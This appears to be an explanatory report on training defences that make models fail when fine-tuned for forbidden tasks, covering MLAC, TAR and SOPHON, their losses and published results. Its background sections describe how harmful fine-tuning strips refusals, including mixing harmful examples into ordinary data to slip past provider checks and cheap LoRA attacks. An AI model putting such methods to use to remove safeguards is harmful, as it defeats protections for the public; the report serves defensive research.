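# Collapse-inducing objectives: training models to fail when they are fine-tuned on forbidden tasks

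## Background: harmful fine-tuning and two ways to make it fail

A collapse-inducing objective is a training loss that a developer applies to an AI model before release, so that later training for a forbidden purpose leaves the model useless. The developer decides what to forbid, such as answering questions about weapons, inferring people's private traits from text, or producing a certain kind of image. Researchers devised these objectives in response to harmful fine-tuning, in which someone further trains a released or hosted model on data that teach it a forbidden task or remove its refusals. Collapse-inducing objectives belong to a wider family of defences called immunization and tamper resistance.

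Unlike ordinary safety training, which shapes how a model responds to its users, a collapse-inducing objective targets how the model's parameters will change when somebody else trains it. To understand this, the reader needs some idea of what training does.

### What training does to a model

A neural network computes its output from parameters, also known as weights: plain numbers, billions of them in a modern language model. Training adjusts these numbers to reduce a loss, a single figure for how badly the model does on some data. A language model's task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_V$ into probabilities:

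$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is zero when $p = 1$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

The gradient of the loss, $\nabla\mathcal{L}$, lists how steeply the loss rises with each parameter. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way, over and over:

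$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Suppose a model can begin its reply to a harmful request with only two tokens, "Sorry" with a logit of 2 and "Sure" with a logit of 0. Softmax gives "Sorry" a probability of 88% and "Sure" 12%. An attacker then trains the model on a reply that begins with "Sure". The cross-entropy loss is $-\ln 0.12$, or about 2.1. The gradient for each logit is the predicted probability minus the desired one, which is 0.88 for "Sorry" and −0.88 for "Sure". If the two logits are the only parameters, one step with a learning rate of 1 changes them to 1.12 and 0.88, which raises the probability of "Sure" to 44%. A second step raises it to 71%. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step would have raised it only to 14%.

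The example leaves out the fact that a real network uses the same weights for every task. A step that lowers the loss on one kind of text can therefore raise or lower it on others, which becomes important later.

Fine-tuning is this same process, continued on a much smaller dataset after a model's main training. It needs few computing resources because the model already has general abilities. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the resources needed further. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. The model then computes with $W + BA$, and training changes only $B$ and $A$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, training changes 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

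### Who controls the later training

How much a defender can do depends on who runs the fine-tuning. If a model's weights are open, anyone can download them. An attacker can then choose the data, the loss, the learning rate and the number of steps, and can switch off any filter that came with the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer cannot monitor the copies or recall them. The best open-weight models are also not far behind the best closed ones. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier, and the leading American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

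With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads data while the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. The provider can screen the uploads, limit the learning rate, test the result and close an account. These controls help a lot, but an attacker can still hide harmful examples among ordinary ones. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) tested this in *Self-Destructive Language Models* on an undefended Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. They measured its harmfulness score (the average rating of its answers by a classifier trained to detect harm) and its zero-shot score (average accuracy on general benchmarks, without training for them). The harmfulness score rose from 5.0% to 27.5% when 5% of the fine-tuning data were harmful, and to 76.6% when 20% were. The zero-shot score barely moved, from 51.6% to 51.5%. A provider who checks only whether the customer's model works will therefore miss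 the attack, as *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) also points out.

A defence that the developer builds into the model before release can work in both settings, and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) tests one in both. Open weights are harder to defend because the developer can't respond after release, while an attacker can keep trying new attacks.

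### Why refusal training gives way

Developers commonly teach a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on such requests paired with refusals, and by reinforcement learning from human ratings. Both methods are forms of training, and more training can reverse their effects. In the example above, safety training produced a logit of 2 for "Sorry", and two steps were enough to undo it.

Real models are also vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that custom fine-tuning could break the safeguards of aligned models, and that even harmless datasets could weaken them, though less severely. Ten harmful examples were enough to break the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and fine-tuning on them through OpenAI's own service cost less than 20 cents. Newer models still have this problem. In *RefusalGuard*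 (2026), LoRA fine-tuning on ten harmful examples left Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complying with between 72% and 79% of adversarial requests. Larger models are not much harder to compromise. Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to remove the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under 200 dollars of computing, a case included in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness to what they call trainability. A model that refuses harmful requests still has a harmful gradient (the direction in parameter space that most quickly raises the loss on harmful data), and stepping against it still lowers that loss efficiently. More refusal training makes harmful fine-tuning take slightly more steps but doesn't change the result. Collapse-inducing objectives are meant to change the result, so that the model fails when it is fine-tuned on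 a forbidden task.

### Blocked learning and general collapse

Most of these objectives share a simple outline:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{trap}}(\theta)$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$ preserves the behavior the model should keep, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{trap}}$ is designed to make fine-tuning on forbidden tasks fail, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Methods differ mainly in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{trap}}$, especially in the kind of failure it is meant to cause.

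An attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defender can try to prevent either property. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defences on this basis into "anchoring" and "self-destruction". This report calls them blocked learning and general collapse.

Blocked learning means that the model keeps its other abilities but stays bad at the forbidden task, with a high harmful loss, however hard the attacker trains it. One way to achieve this is to make the harmful gradient small, so that each training step gains little. An attacker can compensate with a higher learning rate, but only up to a point, because large steps overshoot where the loss surface curves sharply. Nguyen and colleagues show that a step is sure to reduce the loss as long as the learning rate $\eta$ stays below $2/\sigma_{\max}$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest curvature,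 and they try to combine small harmful gradients with very uneven curvature. Their proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which a large network does not have, so it is more a guide than a guarantee. Another way is to simulate attacks during the defensive training and penalise the model whenever they succeed.

General collapse means that training on the forbidden task destroys the model's abilities on all tasks. The harmful loss may fall as the attacker hoped, but the loss on everything else rises. This is possible because all tasks share the same weights. If the defender can make the gradient of the loss on harmful data (the harmful gradient) point in the opposite direction to the gradient of the loss on ordinary data (the benign gradient), each training step that lowers the harmful loss will raise the loss on ordinary data.

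In principle, general collapse has an advantage over blocked learning because it should do more damage the longer the attacker trains, while a block has to hold for the whole attack. But a customer whose harmless data resemble the forbidden kind could ruin a model by accident, a risk that is smaller or absent with blocked learning. An attacker can also train on ordinary data alongside the harmful data, which works against the collapse. Experiments are needed to determine whether the advantage holds in practice.

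The field's terms blur the distinction between blocking a model from learning a task and making the whole model collapse. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, introduced the term "self-destructing", which suggests general collapse, but they aimed only to block learning. They define a self-destructing model as one that resists adaptation to harmful tasks and remains useful for desired ones, and a footnote adds that it should allow good predictions or further fine-tuning on the desired tasks. Zloczower and colleagues accordingly classify the paper's method, MLAC, and its successor, TAR, as anchoring. Later authors used the name "self-destructing" literally, for models meant to collapse. A method's name is thus a poor guide to what its loss is meant to do, and a result that counts as success for one aim can count as failure for the other. For example, if a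 defence meant to block a single task leaves the model unable to produce proper English, it has failed, even though the attacker gets nothing useful.

### What a method has to show

Whatever its aim, a method must preserve normal use of the model, allow legitimate fine-tuning to work, and make forbidden fine-tuning fail. *Immunization against Harmful Fine-Tuning Attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) calls these requirements stability, trainability and resistance.

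Resistance to harmful fine-tuning can be strong or weak. Let $f$ measure harmfulness and let $\phi$ be the highest level that the defender will accept. Strong resistance keeps $f$ at or below $\phi$ for any number of training steps. Weak resistance only delays the point at which $f$ exceeds $\phi$, ideally beyond the attacker's budget. Casper and colleagues doubt that defenders can do better than delay, since enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. They also note that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so delay may not help much. Rosati and colleagues add that resistance must generalize to harmful examples that the defensive training never included, because the defender will not have the attacker's data.

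They treat the trainability condition as optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected against harmful fine-tuning. They still advise keeping it, because people with no bad intentions will look for ways to remove a defence that gets in the way of ordinary work. A fine-tuning service can hardly treat the condition as optional, since fine-tuning is its product.

Researchers check normal use with zero-shot scores, and trainability by fine-tuning the model on harmless tasks such as sorting news articles or solving school mathematics problems. Resistance is harder to measure because a harmfulness score alone can be misleading. A model may score low because it still refuses or because it can no longer form a sentence, and it may score high because a classifier marks its answers as harmful even though they contain nothing useful.

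One of the runs by Zloczower and colleagues shows how this happens. They attacked Qwen3-8B after protecting it with VAA, a defence that trains a model to refuse while its weights are slightly perturbed. Harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241 by the end. Meanwhile, accuracy on general benchmarks dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, about what guessing would score on four-option questions. Harmfulness fell because the attack had broken the model, rather than because the defence had recovered.

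Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model's harmfulness score exceeds 10% and its zero-shot score exceeds 30%. The rule is sensible, though the cut-offs are rough. The zero-shot score comes from general benchmarks, which do not test skill at the forbidden task, so a model that scores 29% might still be good enough at one narrow and dangerous thing. Harmfulness scores also can't be compared between papers, because each paper uses its own classifier.

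Finally, a test needs an undefended model, attacked in the same way, for comparison. Rosati and colleagues recommend trying learning rates from too low for any learning to high enough to ruin the model, and at the upper end any model will collapse, with or without a trap. When Wang and colleagues attacked an undefended Llama-2-7B at their highest learning rate, its zero-shot score fell from 51.6% to 48.9%, while its harmfulness score rose from 5.0% to 77.5%. If a defended copy collapses under the same attack, the collapse can be attributed to the defence.

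## The first self-destructing models: MLAC and its successor TAR

Henderson and four colleagues at Stanford University came up with the idea of training a model to resist misuse. They presented it at a workshop in 2022 and published it at a conference on AI ethics in 2023. Many proposals to prevent the misuse of open models would control access to the weights by limiting who may download them, setting licence terms, or having a review board decide how to release them. Such restrictions also keep out people with no bad intentions. Henderson and colleagues wanted to leave access open and make misuse harder instead.

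### Task blocking

They called their goal task blocking. A model blocks a task when adapting it to that task takes so much effort that an attacker would rather start from scratch with a randomly initialized network. Blocking only has to remove the head start that a pretrained model normally gives, so the task can still be possible to learn.

If the attacker has little data, the head start consists of learning more from the same examples. Henderson and colleagues measure it by comparing the best result the attacker can get from the released weights $\theta$ with the best result from random weights $\theta_r$, given the same $n$ examples:

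$$E_n(\theta) = \max_f M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_f M\big(f(\theta_r, D_n)\big)$$

Here $M$ is accuracy or some other measure of skill, $D_n$ is the set of examples, and $f$ ranges over the attacker's ways of fine-tuning. For an ideal self-destructing model, the average of $E_n$ over different dataset sizes is zero or less. An attacker with plenty of data can still save computation by starting from a pretrained model. Henderson and colleagues define a similar measure for that saving, but they tested only the first measure.

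Under this definition, the protection depends on how hard the task is for a randomly initialized network to learn. If such a network learns the task quickly, even a perfect block gives no protection. The developer must also know the forbidden task in advance and have data for it.

### The inner and outer loops

Their method, Meta-Learned Adversarial Censoring (MLAC), reverses the goal of MAML, an algorithm that co-author Chelsea Finn had helped to develop. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML to find starting weights from which a model can learn a new task in a few steps. MAML fine-tunes a copy of the model, checks how well the copy does, and changes the starting weights so that the next copy will do better, whereas MLAC changes them so that it will do worse.

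The model in MLAC has a shared body, with weights $\theta$, and two small output layers on top of it, one for the wanted task and one for the forbidden task. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The inner loop simulates an attack. It fine-tunes a copy of the body on forbidden data for $K$ steps, passing through the weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$.
2. MLAC measures the forbidden-task loss $\ell_h$ at each of these points, on a separate batch of examples, and the wanted-task loss $\ell_d$ at the original weights.
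3. The outer loop changes the original weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \Big( \ell_d(\theta) - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell_h(\theta_k) \Big)$$

4. MLAC adjusts the attacker's output layer and learning rate to lower the forbidden-task loss, which makes the next simulated attack stronger.

The third step raises the attacker's loss after fine-tuning because of the minus sign inside the brackets. The term $\ell_d$ preserves performance on the wanted task. Without it, MLAC could make the body useless for every task.

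If a forbidden task has only two possible answers, a model that always gives the wrong one has a very high loss, but anyone can flip its answers to get a perfect classifier. MLAC therefore fits the best linear correction to the simulated attacker's outputs before it measures the loss, so that flipping the answers no longer helps.

### Second derivatives and the first-order approximation

To change the starting weights in the right direction, the outer loop needs to know how they affect the weights after the attack. Take a model with a single weight and an attack of a single step, $\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha L'(\theta_0)$, where $\alpha$ is the attacker's learning rate. The chain rule gives

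$$\frac{dL(\theta_1)}{d\theta_0} = L'(\theta_1)\,\big(1 - \alpha L''(\theta_0)\big)$$

The second derivative $L''$ is the curvature of the loss. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the curvature is 5, the factor in brackets is 0.5. A small shift in the starting weight then shifts the attacked weight by half as much, because the attack undoes the other half.

With many weights and $K$ steps, the factor becomes a product of matrices, which Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, write out:

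$$\nabla_{\theta_0} L(\theta_K) = \Big[\prod_{j=0}^{K-1} (I - \alpha H_j)\Big] \nabla L(\theta_K)$$

$H_j$ is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives at step $j$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, which is too many to store, but software can compute its product with a vector directly. This still takes extra passes through the network and enough memory to hold the whole simulated attack.

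The first-order approximation replaces the entire product with $I$, which ignores how the starting weights affect the attack's steps. The defender runs the attack, computes the gradient at the attacked weights, and applies it to the starting weights as if any change to them would carry through in full. In the one-weight example, the estimated effect is twice the true one, and if the curvature were above 10, the estimate would have the wrong sign.

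Using the first-order version seems to do little harm in MAML. Finn and colleagues found that it did nearly as well as the full version on a standard image benchmark and ran about a third faster. Nichol and colleagues partly explain why. When the steps are small, the full gradient contains a term that makes the gradients from different batches of a task agree, so learning from one batch helps with the next. The first-order version keeps this term at half strength. When the objective is reversed to block a task, the same term should make the batches help each other less.

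### The experiment with biographies

Henderson and colleagues tried to stop a model from inferring people's gender from their professional biographies, while keeping its ability to identify their professions. Gender stood in for traits such as religion or sexual orientation, which a repressive state might want to extract from text. The biographies came from Bias in Bios, a dataset for studying bias in classifiers. The task was originally too easy, since a random network reached over 90% accuracy from ten examples. They therefore replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their", which gave a pretrained model some advantage over a random one for MLAC to remove.

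To save computing, they used BERT-tiny, a miniature version of Google's language model BERT, and trained it with MLAC for 50,000 steps. They then gave the attacker 20, 50, 100 or 200 labelled biographies that MLAC had not trained on. They ran an automatic search of 50 trials to find the attacker's best combination of learning rate, batch size, number of steps (up to 1,000) and layers to freeze, and repeated the search six times with different examples. They used the full evaluation set to choose the settings, which is more help than a real attacker would have.

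For comparison, they attacked a random network, the ordinary BERT-tiny, and a BERT-tiny fine-tuned on professions. They also attacked a model protected by adversarial censoring, an older method that removes information about a forbidden label from a model's internal representations without simulating fine-tuning.

In the paper's charts, the attacked MLAC model predicted gender about as accurately as the random network at all four dataset sizes, so pretraining had given the attacker almost no advantage. Adversarial censoring, which is equivalent to MLAC without the inner steps or the linear correction of the outputs, had no apparent effect. The inner steps mattered most. Simulating 16 of them was enough to hold accuracy near the random network's level, even though the real attacks could run for 1,000 steps. The linear correction helped only modestly. The MLAC model predicted professions better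 than an ordinary BERT-tiny fine-tuned on a few examples, which is not surprising after so much training on that task.

This is good evidence that simulating the attack helps, but the experiment was very small. The forbidden task had two possible answers, and the attacker had at most 200 examples, drawn from the same dataset as the defender's. It is therefore unclear whether the block would have held against other biographies. Henderson and colleagues left to future work the question of whether the model could still learn wanted tasks by fine-tuning. They also did not show that the method could work on a large model that writes text, where simulating attacks takes far more compute. Henderson called the research area "extremely nascent" in Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023).

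### TAR: the same loop in a large language model

Two years after the workshop paper, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the loop to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), begins by giving the model an ordinary safeguard. To restrict knowledge of biology, for example, they first trained the model to turn its internal representations of biology texts into noise. Fine-tuning easily removes a safeguard of this kind, so a second phase trains the model to withstand fine-tuning:

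$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model is in the state the defender wants. The other term preserves normal use by combining the usual prediction loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's internal representations of that text.

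TAR uses the first-order approximation because differentiating through whole attacks on a model of this size may not be feasible. It fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, computes the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ at points along the way, and applies the sum of these gradients to the pre-attack weights. Every point on the path counts as the end of a shorter attack, so one run provides many attacks of different lengths. For each subject, Tamirisa and colleagues simulated six kinds of attack, which differed in data and learning rate, and ran 750 outer steps.

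### Why maximum entropy

Following MLAC, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ would be a negated cross-entropy, which pushes the attacker's loss as high as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues found that maximizing cross-entropy can make training diverge, because it has no upper limit. When they capped it, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps of the simulated attack. The loss stayed low in later steps, so an attacker could succeed by continuing to fine-tune.

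They chose to maximize entropy instead, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, $\ln V$, when all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. In the earlier two-token example, probabilities of 88% and 12% give an entropy of 0.37, and an even split gives 0.69. Llama-3 has 128,256 tokens, so its maximum is about 11.76. At that maximum, its predictions are no better than random guesses, and its cross-entropy is also about 11.76, whichever token comes next.

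The attacker's loss is therefore high, but the target is finite, and the model can meet it at every step of the attack, as it eventually did in the simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the aim as keeping the attacker's loss flat at a high value, rather than only raising its starting point. Maximum entropy also closes MLAC's flipped-label loophole, because an exceptionally low probability for the correct token still reveals which token is correct, whereas equal probabilities reveal nothing.

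Training a model to have high entropy does not protect it without the simulated attacks. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained Llama-3 only to have high entropy on biology texts, its accuracy on questions about hazardous biology fell from 70.5% to 33.2%, but fine-tuning brought it back to an average of 65.8%. Adversarial censoring had failed in the same way on BERT-tiny.

When the forbidden behavior is compliance with harmful requests, the model should refuse rather than guess blindly. TAR therefore uses a preference loss, which is low if the attacked model still assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer.

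### TAR's results in 2024

Tamirisa and colleagues measured forbidden knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself hazardous. Guessing would score 25%. The researchers attacked each model in 24 to 26 ways, by default with 500 steps of fine-tuning. They also attacked models protected by LLMU, a method for making a model unlearn a subject, and models protected by a version of MLAC that they had adapted to language models.

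| WMDP accuracy | Undefended model | LLMU after attacks | Adapted MLAC after attacks | TAR after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 50.6% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 33.6% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 35.1% | 28.6% |

Biosecurity is the most informative row because the undefended model scored highest there. TAR did far better than the alternatives, but it lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by an average of 10.6 percentage points before any attack. In the biosecurity model, a weaker setting of $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ reduced this loss by more than half but let accuracy on the forbidden questions recover to 39.9%. The adapted MLAC lost even more general knowledge than TAR, though the team that adapted it also developed TAR.

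The averages make TAR look safer than it was, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. TAR was less reliable against LoRA, which none of the simulated attacks had used, and against some unfamiliar learning rates. Its resistance depended heavily on which attacks were simulated in training. An early version failed against attacks that combined a phase of ordinary data with a phase of biology data, after which accuracy averaged 58.7%. When Tamirisa and colleagues added an attack of this kind to the training, that average fell to 29.7%. A developer can therefore train a model to resist a known attack, but an attacker who has the weights can look for one that the developer missed.

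TAR protected refusals much less well. After five fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3. The defence also made the model less safe for normal use, because before the attacks these attempts succeeded 31.4% of the time against TAR and 14.7% against the ordinary model.

These are corrected figures. After the first release, other researchers found that TAR's resistance to 1,000-step attacks depended on the order of the attacker's data. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the discrepancy with their own results to a bug that made their tests reuse data orders from the defensive training. With the bug fixed, resistance was mostly consistent for 500 steps and variable after that. They also retrained their models after finding forbidden material in the supposedly harmless data. The researchers who discovered the effect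 of data order also varied other details of the attacks, and Zloczower and colleagues note that the results of this work overturned conclusions from the original tests.

### Blocked learning with side effects

Both methods are designed for blocked learning, since their objectives reward the attacked model's failure only on the forbidden task. Zloczower and colleagues point out that the same kind of training loop could be used to produce general collapse if the defender rewarded failure on every task instead.

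In practice, TAR caused some general damage. When it kept forbidden knowledge low after an attack, the model's general knowledge was also low. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because they see preserving the model's other abilities as the attacker's job. They acknowledge that the damage could also hurt ordinary users, who would have to keep forbidden material out of their own data.

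Harmless fine-tuning did work in the one case tested. Training on economics texts raised the biosecurity model's accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on the forbidden questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The learning rate in that test was a tenth or less of the rate in most of the attacks, so the result may not hold for users who need to change the model more.

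## SOPHON for image classifiers: inverse cross-entropy and uniform predictions

A few months before TAR appeared, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), at Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Ant Group, introduced *SOPHON*, a similar method for image models. They named it after a supercomputer that aliens use to sabotage technology on Earth in the novel *The Three-Body Problem*. SOPHON has the same inner and outer loops as MLAC, though they do not cite it. They also explain why the obvious defensive loss is unstable, and they replace it with two new losses for classifiers and a third, the denial-of-service loss, for models that generate images.

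### The goals

Deng and colleagues started from non-transferable learning, in which a developer trains a classifier to do well on one kind of image and badly on another, forbidden kind. Earlier methods did not account for fine-tuning after release, so an attacker with a few labelled examples of the forbidden images could train the model to classify them well.

SOPHON therefore has three goals. The protected model should do its original task about as well as before (intactness), do badly at the forbidden task when released (non-transferability), and still do badly at that task after an attacker has fine-tuned it (non-fine-tunability). The standard for the last goal is the same as MLAC's, the effort of training a new network from scratch. Deng and colleagues call it a partial success for the attacker if the resulting model is better than one trained from scratch but worse than one fine-tuned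 from the original.

SOPHON does not require the model to remain good at learning permitted tasks, and the paper reports no test of whether it does. This is a serious gap because people mostly download pretrained classifiers to fine-tune them.

### Suppression and repair

Written as a single objective, SOPHON looks much like MLAC:

$$\min_\theta \; -\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{forbidden}}(\phi(\theta))\big] + \mu\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}(\theta)$$

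Here $\phi$ is one way of fine-tuning the model, and $\phi(\theta)$ are the weights it produces. The first term averages the attacker's loss over many ways of fine-tuning, and $\mu$ sets how much the original task counts relative to that average.

SOPHON handles the two terms in turn, starting each iteration with what Deng and colleagues call fine-tuning suppression. It simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on forbidden images for up to 50 steps, and after every step it measures the copy's error on a separate batch of forbidden images. It then sums these errors and changes the original weights so that the next simulated attack will do worse.

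The second phase, normal training reinforcement, repairs the damage to the model's performance on the original task by training on the original data with the usual cross-entropy loss. By default, SOPHON alternates one update of each kind for 800 iterations. This version drops the factor $\mu$, so the balance between the phases depends on their learning rates and the number of updates in each.

The simulated attacks vary because the defender cannot know how a real attacker will train. SOPHON picks each attack's learning rate from five values between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$, and its batch size from five values between 50 and 250 images. The attacker either keeps the whole model or resets its last layer to random values, then trains all the layers. Every attack uses the Adam optimizer, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Deng and colleagues ran three attacks per iteration, one on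 each of three GPUs. They used the same first-order approximation as TAR and acknowledge that it may make the method less accurate.

### Why maximizing cross-entropy runs away

The simplest way to suppress a forbidden task is to maximize the attacker's cross-entropy, but the gradient shows a problem with this. If a classifier gives the true class a probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's logit is $p - 1$, as in the earlier two-token example. A defender who maximizes the loss adds this negative gradient instead of subtracting it, so the logit falls.

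At $p = 0.9$ the gradient is −0.1, and at $p = 0.01$ it is −0.99. The gradient is therefore small while the classifier is good at the forbidden task, and about ten times as large once the classifier is already useless. The defender's objective never stops pushing the loss up, because the loss has no maximum. In a deep network, the gradient for a weight also depends on the sizes of other weights and of the signals passing through them. As these grow, the steps can grow too, which can make the weights larger still.

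Deng and colleagues wanted a loss whose gradient shrinks as the classifier gets worse.

### Inverse cross-entropy

Their first solution is to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ICE}} = -\ln(1 - p)$$

This is the cross-entropy for the statement "the image does not belong to this class". It is large when the classifier is confidently right and zero when $p$ is zero. To find its gradient, multiply the slope of the loss with respect to $p$, which is $1/(1-p)$, by the slope of $p$ with respect to the true logit, which for softmax is $p(1-p)$:

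$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{ICE}}}{\partial z_{\text{true}}} = \frac{1}{1-p} \cdot p(1-p) = p$$

The gradient with respect to the true class's logit is $p$, so it shrinks as the true class's probability falls. For any other class $i$, the derivative of $p$ with respect to that class's logit is $-p\,p_i$, which gives a gradient of $-p\,p_i/(1-p)$. A training step therefore raises the wrong classes' logits, with larger increases for the more probable classes.

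*NLNL* (2019) had already used the inverse cross-entropy formula to train classifiers on data with unreliable labels. It picks a random class other than the given label and trains the network to predict that the image does not belong to that class, which is usually true. SOPHON applies the same loss to the image's real class, so it trains the network to make a false prediction.

### KL divergence from uniform predictions

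The second loss pushes the classifier to give all $C$ classes the same probability, $1/C$. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KLU}} = \sum_{i=1}^{C} \frac{1}{C} \ln \frac{1/C}{p_i} = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \ln (C\,p_i)$$

Apart from a constant, this is ordinary cross-entropy with a desired probability of $1/C$ for every class. The gradient is again the predicted probability minus the desired one, $p_i - 1/C$, and is zero when the predictions are uniform.

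The table compares the three losses on a ten-class classifier, assuming that the nine wrong classes share the remaining probability equally. It gives each loss and how much one defensive step with a learning rate of 1 would change the true class's logit.

| Defender's objective | Loss at $p = 0.9$ | Change in logit | Loss at $p = 0.01$ | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize cross-entropy | 0.11 | −0.10 | 4.61 | −0.99 |
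| Minimize inverse cross-entropy | 2.30 | −0.90 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Minimize KL from uniform | 1.76 | −0.80 | 0.14 | +0.09 |

Both new losses have large gradients at the start of training and small ones at the end, but they lead the model to different predictions. When the true class has probability $p = 0.01$, a tenth of what random guessing would give it, inverse cross-entropy is already close to its minimum, while the uniform loss pushes the probability back up towards 10%.

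This argument about shrinking gradients fits plain gradient descent best. SOPHON's outer loop uses Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so smaller gradients do not shrink the steps in proportion. Still, the two new losses have a lower bound, whereas cross-entropy can be increased without limit.

The published training runs are consistent with the theory. Deng and colleagues show five failed runs that maximized cross-entropy. In some, the loss became "not a number", the value a computer returns after an invalid calculation. In others, it jumped abruptly or diverged, and the model fitted poorly. The new losses stayed stable over 4,000 iterations, and Deng and colleagues saw no instability in more than 200 uses. They do not say how many cross-entropy runs succeeded, so the failure rate is unknown. But Tamirisa and colleagues saw the same divergence while developing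 TAR. In their survey and benchmark of such methods, *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025) also conclude that losses with a definite target converge better than losses that only drive the error up.

### Blocking one task or all of them

Inverse cross-entropy requires the correct label for every forbidden image, because it lowers the probability that the model assigns to that label. It therefore blocks only the task that the labels describe. Deng and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants to prevent racial profiling from photographs of faces. If the photographs are labelled by race, inverse cross-entropy should suppress classification by race and leave other tasks, such as classification by gender, intact.

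The uniform loss needs only the photographs, not their labels, which makes it easier to prepare. It penalizes every confident prediction about them, so it should suppress all classification of faces, whatever the labels mean. This makes it harder to get around by inventing a new task on the same images, but it also removes more abilities that legitimate users could use. Each dataset in the classification experiments had only one set of labels, so this difference between the two losses is predicted from the formulas and was not tested there.

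### The direction of the KL divergence

TAR also pushes an attacked model towards uniform predictions, by maximizing entropy. The two objectives have the same optimum but differ on the way there, because a KL divergence changes when its two distributions trade places. With $u$ for the uniform distribution, SOPHON minimizes $D_{\text{KL}}(u \,\|\, p)$. Maximizing entropy is the same as minimizing the reverse:

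$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, u) = \ln C - H(p)$$

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues pointed out this relation in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017), while studying how to make ordinary classifiers less overconfident. They showed that the direction of the KL divergence SOPHON later used corresponds to label smoothing, which mixes a little of the uniform distribution into the training labels. They also gave the gradient of the entropy, $p_i(-\ln p_i - H)$, so the two directions can be compared.

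In the ten-class example at $p = 0.9$, a step that maximizes entropy lowers the true logit by 0.40, half as much as a step on SOPHON's uniform loss. At $p = 0.999$, the entropy step lowers it by only 0.009, compared with 0.90 for SOPHON's loss. The difference comes from the factor $p_i$ in the entropy gradient, which makes classes with almost no probability contribute almost nothing. SOPHON's loss weights every class equally, so a single class with probability near zero is enough to make the loss large.

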